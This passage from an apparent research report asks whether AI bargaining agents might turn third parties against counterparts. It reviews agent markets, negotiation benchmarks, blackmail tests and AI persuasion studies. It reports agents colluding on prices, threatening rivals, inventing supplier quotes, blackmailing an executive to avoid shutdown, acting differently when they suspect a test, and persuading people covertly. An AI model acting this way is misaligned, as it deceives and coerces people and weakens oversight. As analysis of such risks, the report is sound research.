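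The closest experiment to the missing one uses party games. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games such as Werewolf, where players with secret roles argue and then vote on whom to remove. To get a rival voted out, the model has to turn several other players against them, although those players are still judges because their votes decide the matter.

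Rewarding only wins and losses did not reliably teach models to influence other players. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 during training but finished at 0.38. In Avalon, a game about hidden traitors, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, while two other games showed little lasting improvement. The models did learn to steer votes when Zhang and colleagues rewarded that directly. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because a win depends on many things besides one persuasive speech. The leverage tactic takes more steps than swaying a vote, so it would probably be harder to learn for a model rewarded only for the final rate.

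A developer could shorten the chain by accident. The hospital's agent also writes routine announcements, and a developer might train it for that job on how many patients read, share or reply to them, and separately train it on contract rates. The first kind of training would teach the agent to provoke patients, and the second to value a higher rate. The agent would then only have to discover that provoking patients can help raise the rate, which a capable model might work out from the facts of the case without any training on the combination.

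Habits learned in one setting can also spread to others. The models that Wei and colleagues trained on Old Bailey trials fabricated more claims when they later tried to sell a house viewing or give nutrition advice. Williams and colleagues also found that manipulation often carried over between their settings. But in each new setting, the model was trying to influence the person it was talking to. No training study published by early December 2026 seems to have given an agent both a counterpart and an outside public, so nobody has measured whether the habit extends to people who matter only because the counterpart fears them.

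## Simulated negotiations and markets

Operators usually build a bargaining agent by giving an already trained model a goal and some tools, rather than training one from scratch. Researchers can do the same in a simulated market or negotiation and record which tactics the model uses.

As in the training experiments, though, an agent that never appealed to the public may simply have had no public to appeal to.

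### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built the well-known simulated market *Vending-Bench 2*. A model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. According to the prompt, only the final bank balance counts as success. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one individually.

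Customers in the Arena are judges, because their purchases determine the payoff. Suppliers are counterparts, and so are rivals when the models negotiate with them over prices. The only third party outside these roles is management, which has an inbox for reports.

The July 2026 round put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Antipov (2026), in *Заработал больше всех — и тут же начал угрожать конкурентам*, reports that Opus 5 at first refused to fix prices because that would break the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed price-fixing to its rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused and said Opus should be removed from the test for acting illegally. Opus then tried threats and rewards. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi.

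According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every email to management got the same automatic reply, "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon," and nobody intervened.

If management's inbox had worked, agents could have used management as leverage. Suppose a rival gains $500 by undercutting an agreed price and would lose $3,000 if management removed its machine. An agent could threaten to report the rival's unpaid refunds unless it stops undercutting. The threat works if the rival puts the chance that management will act above one in six, because its expected loss is then more than $500. In the July round, the actual chance was zero. An agent that had read one automatic reply had little reason to send another report and no reason to give in to a rival's threat to send one.

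Neither Antipov nor TechRepublic describes an agent using a report, or the threat of one, to win a concession. The closest example is GPT-5.6 Sol's demand for Opus's removal, but Antipov does not say who received the demand or whether Sol offered to drop it in return for something.

Turning customers against a rival would probably not have worked either. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as influences on sales, so a machine's reputation may have had no effect. Opus 5 seems to have noticed something like this in one run, when it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and, as TechRepublic points out, still won. A real vending company that kept customers' money would eventually have to deal with bad reviews. Opus 5's reasoning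 suggests that it considers whether complaints will cost it money, and an agent would need to make a similar calculation before stirring up complaints about someone else.

An agent with an email account can write to outsiders whether or not its designers expected it to. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original version of the test, in which a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent decided to close its business and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The agent appealed to an outside authority unprompted, but it was confused and wasn't bargaining for anything. All the models tested had some runs that went wrong, a few of them in "meltdown" loops from which the models rarely recovered.

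### Quotes from suppliers who never made them

In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three new models, and none of them colluded (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. Opus 5.5 also faced different rivals, so the difference can't be attributed to the model alone, but that many refusals are hard to explain by the choice of rivals.

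All three models deceived their suppliers, however. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results, product by product, as its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 for a product to match a price of $2.45, then told another supplier that the wholesaler charged $2.45. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in front of it at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so these were not memory errors.

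A buyer with a cheaper supplier gets a better payoff if negotiations fail, and an invented quote makes the current supplier believe the buyer has that alternative. The matched price fits Muthoo's account of outside options, in which a seller concedes just enough to stop the buyer from leaving. The lie saved at most 35 cents a can, but the exact amount is unclear because the new supplier might have undercut $1.35 anyway.

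An agent that fakes a quote from an outside supplier changes what its counterpart believes but does nothing to influence the supplier. The invented complaints in the hospital example would work the same way. Models already invent facts about outsiders to get better terms, without anyone suggesting it. Inventing public anger would be a small step from there, and the agent would not have to post anything or contact patients or newspapers.

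Imitation is a likely origin of the bluffs about rival quotes, since human buyers have long used them and written about them. A list of false prices that all differ from the true ones by the same ratio looks more like planning within the task. The idea may have come from human texts and the figures from the case at hand.

Another plan came closer to the logic of the November post. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. A competitor with no other source of stock would lose a great deal if the two fell out. Fable 5 had therefore worked out for itself that it could gain by making disagreement worse for the other side. It planned to use control over supply to do this, whereas the hospital's agent used patients.

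None of this was necessary for success. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average in the solo test, $15,515, and Andon Labs found that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, came second with $14,428.

### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a friendlier market, in which Claude agents spent a week buying and selling personal belongings for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, with a budget of $100 each. The agents posted listings in a Slack channel and haggled in ordinary language without asking the employees for approval. Anthropic carried out the deals from only one of the four runs. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

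Every agent in a run shared one channel, and staff could watch two of the four runs, so an agent could have complained publicly that a seller was asking too much. Anthropic reports no such complaint, and one wouldn't have helped. The median price was $12, and a buyer who failed to agree lost only the chance to own a particular item, such as a lamp or snowboard. Colleagues who disapproved of a seller could not intervene once trading began. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market "especially competitive or adversarial".

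Some sellers were vulnerable to that kind of pressure, though. One participant asked for a gentle approach because his trading partners were his coworkers and it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". His reputation in the office probably mattered more to him than a few dollars on any item. A buyer's agent that knew this could have got a discount by threatening to call him greedy in the channel. But agents had no reason to know it, and they all represented people who would meet afterwards.

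Bystanders did affect prices through ordinary competition. When Claude Opus 4.5 offered a lab-grown ruby at $60, several interested buyers pushed the price up to $65. In another run, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. The extra bidders improved the seller's disagreement payoff (what it could expect if a deal fell through) because it could turn to another buyer.

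Across all items that sold more than once, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. People with the weaker agent did not notice they were worse off. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. If owners can't tell from a deal how good their agent is, they probably can't tell from it whether the agent pressured third parties.

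### Asking for a supervisor

Refund desks and billing departments give an agent more reason to look for outside help, because they can refuse to concede. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on SovereignNegotiation-Bench, where they negotiated bills, refunds, rents and similar matters for a simulated user. In one of the seven versions of each case, the institution claimed that its offer was final and that no appeal existed, and it ignored evidence until the agent escalated. An appeal did exist, and using it made the institution willing to concede more.

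The models escalated in 56% of the cases where an institution stonewalled, ranging from 7% for the smallest Qwen model to 75% for GLM-4.7-Flash. They were escalating to somebody within the same institution. Liu's prompt lists eight possible actions and describes "escalate" as asking "for a supervisor or other escalation". A supervisor works for the counterpart, like the insurer's sales staff in the earlier example, so escalation can exploit divisions within the institution but doesn't involve the public. The models also didn't have to discover this option, because the prompt listed it.

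One agent did invoke a third party whose reaction could hurt the other side. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, acting for a customer of an internet provider that had offered a $140 credit, demanded $165 and warned that the customer would file a formal complaint with the state utilities body unless the credit was at least $145. The provider settled at exactly $145 because the warning disclosed the customer's minimum, not because of the threat. Liu programmed the institutions to respond to evidence, escalation and disclosures, and when an agent reveals the lowest amount its user will take, the institution offers that amount and holds it.

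The agent may not have thought of the complaint by itself either. The one prompt that Liu prints in full, about a hospital bill, includes the user's plan to request a formal billing audit if the talks fail. If the internet customer's prompt had a similar line about a complaint, the agent was passing on its user's plan.

Liu also ran these models with their reasoning switched off or kept short, and the largest had 120 billion parameters. The runs don't show whether a stronger model with time to reason would look beyond the supervisor. Liu's scoring wouldn't penalise a model for threatening to go to a regulator or a newspaper, because it only checks whether the agent had permission to take binding steps, such as accepting an offer, or to share protected documents.

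### When pressure ends the talks

Smith and colleagues had two AI assistants negotiate a meeting time over up to 12 turns, and told one assistant to persuade, deceive or coerce the other. They scored the result for that assistant's user from 0 to 1. Deception raised the average score by 0.28 to 0.29. Persuasion had almost no effect on average, because negotiations that ended without a meeting offset the better terms it won in others. Failed negotiations also offset most of the gains from coercion.

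Deception probably didn't have this problem because the deceived assistant didn't know there was anything to resist. An assistant under open pressure can recognize it and walk away.

To study coercion, Smith and colleagues gave assistants tools they could use against the other side. Some tools caused operational trouble, and others put a named person's reputation and finances at risk. Reputational harm implies that other people will think less of the person, but there was no public to convince, and the other assistant learned of the harm through a system alert. The assistant using the tools was following an instruction to coerce.

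The breakdowns matter for anyone thinking about the November post. In that example the hospital gets 50 without a post, 60 with one, and 20 if the talks fail. If a deal was certain before, and the post makes the insurer angry enough to walk away with probability p, the hospital can expect

60(1 − p) + 20p

This falls below 50 once p exceeds 25%. In Buxbaum's data, the hospital left the network in 28% of the disputes where one side publicly threatened to end the contract. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some of those contracts would have lapsed anyway and some lapses ended within weeks. But they are close enough that an agent would need to weigh the risk carefully before posting. Invented complaints sent privately to the insurer would carry less of this risk as long as the insurer believed them.

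### Agents that gossip

Agents have also talked to third parties about one another in experiments on cooperation. In RepuNet, a system from May 2025, agents form opinions of their partners from experience and gossip, and can cut ties with those they distrust. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, from February 2026, agents publish messages about how others behaved. In both, sharing this information helped agents keep cooperating when each could have gained by exploiting the rest.

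Gossip makes bystanders' opinions affect an agent's score. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point to help someone, and receiving help is worth 3 points. Refusing to help saves the agent 1 point, but if word of the refusal leads its next partner to refuse in turn, it loses 3. Refusing therefore leaves the agent worse off on average if the chance of this is above one-third.

A supplier or an insurer could fear gossip just as the translator does who gives up $500 to avoid bad reviews. The researchers were studying whether gossip keeps groups honest, so they built it into the system and did not test whether an agent would offer to keep quiet in exchange for better terms. The agents in RepuNet also preferred to pass on good news about others, whereas an agent seeking leverage would need bad news. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, models with stronger reasoning cooperated more in line with their incentives,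 while ordinary chat models often cooperated even when it didn't benefit them. This gives some reason to think that the stronger models would also recognize the value of threatening to gossip.

### Threats to expose a person

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models wrote to him and threatened to reveal the affair if he went ahead. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

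The models could email the executive's wife and colleagues, outsiders whose opinion could harm him, and offered to spare him that harm if he gave way. This is nearly the kind of third-party leverage this report examines. Nobody had told the models to use it; they worked it out from the information they had.

The experiment still differs from the November post in several ways. The models threatened to reveal a secret to a handful of people who would readily be upset by it, whereas a hospital's agent has to make thousands of patients care about a contract they have never read. The model in the scenario was also protecting itself from shutdown, while a bargaining agent would be seeking a better price for its operator. Finally, the researchers deliberately left the model few other options and put information about the affair in its inbox shortly before the deadline, so it did not have to search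 hard for leverage.

Anthropic has since reported that its models from late 2025 onwards almost never make the threat in this scenario. Training seems to have removed the behaviour there, but it is less clear how far the change extends to other scenarios. Opus 5, one of those models, still threatened its rivals in July 2026 when they wouldn't fix prices. Blackmail over an affair is easy to recognise as wrong, but a truthful post about a contract dispute looks like something a responsible hospital might publish. A model could therefore learn never to blackmail anyone and still treat such a post as acceptable.

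### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | Was there a third-party audience? | Could the agent reach it? | Did it? | Was it told to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench Arena, July 2026, as TechRepublic describes it | Only management, which never acted | Yes, by email | No reported use for leverage | No |
| Vending-Bench, September 2026, by Andon Labs | No public with a known effect on payoffs | Agents had email | Invented quotes from outside suppliers | No |
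| Project Deal, by Anthropic | Other agents, and staff in two runs, with little at stake | Yes, in the shared channel | No reported use for leverage | No |
| SovereignNegotiation-Bench, by Liu | No, only supervisors within the institution | No action for it, though agents could threaten to | One printed threat of an outside complaint | Escalation was a listed action; the complaint may have come from the user |
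| Scheduling talks, by Smith and colleagues | No simulated public | Tools could endanger a person's reputation | Measured only under instruction | Yes |
| RepuNet and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | Yes, other agents | Yes | Yes, to support cooperation | Gossip was part of the design |
| Anthropic's 2025 exposure scenario | Yes, the executive's wife and colleagues | Yes, by email | Older models often threatened to | No |

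None of these experiments combines a negotiation with a public that an agent could choose to win over or leave alone. The exposure scenario comes closest, but its audience had no opinion to change. The vending agents had plenty of freedom and a strong motive, but people's opinions of a rival's machine were unlikely to affect the result.

### What a simulation builds in

Researchers choose which actions an agent can take, and that choice can determine much of the result. If Liu had listed "contact a journalist" next to "escalate", some models would probably have contacted one, but it would have been hard to say they had discovered the tactic. No model could do so without the option. An email account partly avoids this problem because an agent can use it for almost any purpose. That is one reason the letter to the FBI, though muddled, is more interesting than a supervisor request selected from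 a menu.

The wording of the goal matters too. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of Anthropic's testing, describes an earlier round of the Arena with Claude Mythos Preview in which the system prompt threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Such a prompt suggests that the result matters more than how the agent gets it, even though it doesn't name a tactic. Most operators would use milder wording to ask for good terms, and their agents might behave less aggressively.

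Models may also realise that they are in a test. In Anthropic's exposure scenario, Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55% of the runs where it said it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was probably a test. The suspicion may not have caused the restraint, since the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. If it did, deployed agents would make such threats more often than tests suggest. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that almost never made the threat, Anthropic found that suppressing its internal signs of recognising a test brought back some misbehaviour.

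The bias could run the other way in a market. In the June round of Vending-Bench, Fable 5 reasoned that its customers were part of a simulation. A model that believes no real person will lose a refund may treat customers worse than it would treat real ones. Anyone who uses a simulated campaign against an insurer to predict what agents would do to a real insurer has to decide which of the two biases is larger, and the vending results don't show that.

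Even with an ideal bargaining agent, an experiment would need a realistic simulated public. *The PIMMUR Principles*, a critique from September 2025, reviewed more than 40 papers that used language models to simulate groups of people and found recurring weaknesses. The simulated people were often too alike, had no memory, or hardly interacted. Prompts steered them towards the expected outcome, and researchers compared the results with simple theories instead of real human data. About half the time, models could also guess which social experiment they were in. Reruns of five of the studies under stricter conditions often failed to reproduce the published effects.

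Uniformity among simulated patients is a particular problem for this tactic. If a letter gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% chance of complaining and they decide independently, about 100 will complain, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. If the simulated patients are close copies of one another, most of them may react to a given wording in the same way, so the insurer hears from almost nobody or almost everybody. An agent would then learn that the right wording is enough to win the contract. Real patients differ in how ill they are, which doctor they see and whether their employer lets them change plans, and many will not open the letter.

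Simulated audiences can be useful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, people preferred the trained model's sales pitches about as often as the simulated customers had. But choosing between two pitches takes a few seconds. To give a bargaining agent leverage, patients would have to stay angry for weeks, make sacrifices to act on that anger, and then calm down once the two sides sign. A simulation can assume that patients will do all of this, in which case the agent's campaign succeeds because of that assumption.

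Researchers can avoid simulated people by letting agents deal with real ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models devise their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. So far they have had difficulty finding people to talk to. Eight of the businesses on the benchmark's page, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a site called Santa Picked Up, had made between zero and four sales each, and all eight had lost money.

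## Persuasion experiments with people

In most persuasion experiments, participants are paid to hold a conversation with a model. The experiments therefore measure how far a model can persuade someone who is already listening, but a public campaign also has to find an audience.

### Persuasive facts, true and false

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompting did so by up to 27%. Model size mattered less; Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the gain from ten times more computing power at about 1.6 percentage points. The most persuasive set-up combined every method and moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on a 0-to-100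 scale, or 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

These methods worked mainly by adding more information to the conversation, but they also made the information less accurate, much as rewarding persuasion did in the Old Bailey experiment.

Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that tailoring arguments to each person's attitudes and demographics did little to make them more persuasive. That is slightly reassuring about the hospital agent that writes forty thousand different letters. But a letter that names a patient's own doctor also gives the patient useful information, which differs from adjusting an argument to their age or politics. Simon also reports that conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than single, static messages, depending on the model. The November post is a static message, so its effect on the patients who read it might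 be about two-thirds that of a conversation.

In another 2025 study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, chatbots argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in three rounds of messages with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 US presidential election. Support for the candidate the chatbot argued for rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. For a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. Most voters presumably had firmer views about Trump than about psychedelics. Few patients have any view about their hospital's contract, so a bargaining agent would have an easier task in this respect.

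Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding the AI's purpose. The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries Lin's team studied.

### Against debaters and canvassers

A hospital already has a press office, so it matters whether an agent would persuade patients better than the people who work there. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated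 the proposal again. They were not told whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

To help the humans perform well, the researchers offered top performers up to £1,000, let the debaters choose the issues, and paid the debaters for about eight hours of research. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control conversation, in points out of 100.

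| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | The best 87 of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
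| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best individual, a coached debater, scored 4 points below the AI average. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After using it, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

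Limiting the AI's message length and speed had a much clearer effect. Debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and wrote them almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

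Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people moved. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. The correlation fits the 2025 results, but it doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the experiment never varied their number separately from length and speed.

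If the explanation is right, an agent has little advantage over a competent press officer when writing a fifty-word post. Its advantage would come from replying immediately and at length to every patient who writes back.

### From opinions to actions

Patients who merely think worse of the insurer cost it nothing. They have to complain, switch plans or press their employer to do so.

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. After talking with an AI or with one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p.

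Giving away part of an unexpected pound takes a few seconds, whereas changing insurer can take an afternoon and might mean a new doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI persuaded people to sign petitions, which is closer to making a complaint. In that work, the information-heavy style that changes opinions best was less effective at getting people to act, so for the donation experiment they told the AI to focus on what an individual gift achieves. An agent trying to generate complaints might similarly do better by telling patients whom to ring and what a call could achieve than by explaining the contract.

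Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later.

This fading matters less to a bargaining agent than to a party that needs support for years, because the hospital only needs patients to stay angry until it has a contract. But if the effect on patients faded as fast as it did on the voters in Lin's study, a campaign that ended a month before the deadline would have lost two-thirds of its effect by then. An agent would have to keep campaigning until the deadline or start late.

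### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who were using a chatbot for other things. They built a chatbot with features similar to ChatGPT's and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it regularly. Participants mostly chose what to talk about.

After four weeks, the researchers randomly gave 1,422 participants a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The chatbot was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept the ordinary version. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of the policy.

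Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's attitudes normally vary), compared with 0.36 for one overt conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, about a basic income of $1,500 a month, as if it were a vote. On that measure, stealth persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point towards the side the chatbot argued, and the overt conversation moved it by 21 points. The 95% confidence interval for the stealth effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could well be zero.

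The chatbot had fewer chances to bring up basic income than the researchers had expected. They had chosen the topic because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, and they thought nearly every participant in the stealth group would encounter it. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

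Lack of reach explains only part of the tenfold gap, though. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by about 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people it reached. Reaching everybody would therefore have doubled the overall effect, but only to a fifth of that of an overt conversation.

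The rest of the gap probably has to do with the chatbot saying less about basic income in stealth conversations, and saying it longer before the survey. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an overt one. The survey came straight after the overt conversation, but often days or weeks after the last stealth one. Among participants who had an opening within a day of the final survey, the effect on those reached was about 0.14 SD, though these participants were not a random group. Repeating the message doesn't seem to help. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further.

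A similar instruction did work when people were discussing the subject itself. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the same chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD of that shift remained three weeks later.

A survey experiment measures what happens once somebody agrees to discuss a subject, while the field experiment measures what a company could achieve by quietly altering a chatbot that people use for other purposes. The hospital's agent fits neither exactly, because it would write openly about the contract but nobody would pay patients to read what it wrote. The survey results are probably the better guide to how patients who contact the hospital with questions would respond, because they have chosen the subject themselves.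 If the agent also runs the hospital's help line, these patients would reach it during a contract dispute.

An operator might still object to slanted answers on its help line. In the field experiment, people in the stealth group rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### What this does to a whole public

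The average shift in a public's opinion is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each of them. If an agent has overt conversations with 2% of a public, and each conversation has the 21-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured, support moves by 0.02 × 21, or about 0.4 percentage points.

If half the public instead uses a chatbot with the stealth instruction for eight weeks, support moves by 0.5 × 1, or 0.5 points. The 1-point effect is an average over everyone who had the altered chatbot, so that half includes people who never hear the argument. The same confidence interval gives a range of −0.8 to about 1.9 points.

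In an area with 100,000 insurance members, the overt campaign would need 2,000 conversations to win over about 420 people. The stealth campaign would need 50,000 regular users to win over 500, if it won over any. An agent could easily conduct 2,000 conversations, but finding 2,000 people willing to have them would be hard. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters to a paid study and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. A single chat is a much smaller commitment than a three-month study, and patients are more likely to answer their hospital than a stranger. Even so, the overt campaign would need 2% of members to take part, more than twenty times the study's enrollment rate.

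A shift of this size would hardly affect the bargain if those people only left the insurer. Losing 0.42% of its members would lower the insurer's disagreement payoff in the earlier example from 20 to about 19.92, and the hospital would gain about 0.04 under the Nash split. The hospital gained 10 from the November post only because the example assumed that public anger would reduce the insurer's disagreement payoff to zero. None of these experiments suggests that an agent could make a whole public that angry.

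### When a small shift is enough

The agent has to talk to far fewer people when a small group decides something that matters to the insurer. Suppose a school district's benefits committee chooses the health plan for 3,000 employees, and its nine members lean five to four towards keeping this insurer. The agent would have to talk to five people instead of 2,000.

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a human. If each of the five committee members independently had a 48% chance of changing sides, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.52⁵, or 96%. That is surely too high for a real committee, whose members would also hear from the insurer and talk to one another. But even if each had only a 12% chance, the agent would succeed nearly half the time,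 and the insurer could lose 3,000 members at once.

A profession can work in the same way, especially if its members already want to hear from the hospital. For example, 1,000 nurses might be about to vote on whether their union should publicly back the hospital's demand, with 47% in favour. If the agent had an overt conversation with 300 of them, and support within that group rose by 21 points, overall support would rise by 6.3 points to just over 53%. This assumes that nurses are as easy to persuade about their own hospital as the participants were about basic income, which many participants had probably never thought much about.

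A small minority can also matter if the insurer notices it. Suppose the insurer normally gets 50 complaints a week about this hospital. If a quarter of the 420 people from the earlier campaign rang to complain in the same week, the insurer's managers would see complaints roughly triple, but they would not see that average opinion had moved by only 0.4 points.

An agent seeking leverage may not need to change people's minds. Some patients already dislike the insurer, and the agent could simply ask them to call. The experiments mostly measured attitudes, so they provide less evidence of how many sympathetic people a model could get to act. The donation result suggests that AI can prompt action, since it increased both the share of people who gave and the amount that donors gave.

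### Attention, and whether many accounts could supply it

Simon argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention in the first place. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* reports that Hackenburg and Tappin's team raised the same doubt about their 2025 results, since people may not be willing to sustain long, effortful political conversations outside an experiment. The field experiment and data on what people ask chatbots about both support them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data showing that only about 0.51% of American conversations with its Claude models concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. A contract dispute between a hospital and an insurer would normally get less attention than a national election, except from people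 who might lose their doctor.

Cost estimates also suggest that the main constraint is getting people's attention. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the price of reaching people is included. AI makes the writing almost free, so most of the remaining cost is presumably for reaching people. At those prices, winning over 420 members would cost roughly $20,000 to $32,000. A hospital could afford that for a large contract, but an agent acting without permission might have no advertising budget.

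The agent would, however, have the hospital's mailing list. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the people they wrote to, and that messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships, such as between doctors and patients. An agent that writes in the hospital's name can use patients' trust in the hospital. Getting people's attention is therefore less of a problem for a hospital than for an unknown company, but this advantage comes from the hospital's standing, so its press office has it too.

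An agent without an audience could try to get one by running many coordinated accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public, and that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will most help actors who previously lacked the capacity to produce content. But it also predicts that most people will still consume little political news, and that lasting changes in opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale.

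More accounts produce more messages, but people have no more time to read them. A thousand new accounts with no followers might reach nobody. Such accounts could reach people by replying in local groups where patients already talk, but platforms can demand verification. Hackenburg and colleagues expect these checks to increase as AI becomes more powerful. The reports they cite are evidence that these operations exist, but not that they changed opinions.

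More worryingly, short conversations may not show what future models could do. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) thinks AI could soon surpass the best human persuaders, including at sustaining relationships and building movements. An agent that could organise patients into a lasting campaign group would have solved much of the attention problem, because the members would recruit one another. But Linch concedes that laboratory results have mostly not carried over into the real world so far. Industries that depend on persuasion use language models about as much as other white-collar industries do. If models could already do a salesperson's whole job better than a person, those industries would presumably have adopted them much faster.

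Linch's definition of persuasion also includes changing what people think others believe, and using many accounts may work better for that than for changing people's own beliefs. As with the invented complaints, only the insurer would have to believe what was posted. Its staff already monitor what people say about the company, so they would see the agent's posts.

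## Incidents with deployed agents

In February 2026, an AI coding agent published an attack on a man who had refused its work, apparently without being told to. Of the known incidents with deployed agents, this one most resembles the hospital agent's November post, because the agent needed one person's approval and, when he refused, took the dispute to people outside it.

### A rejected contribution

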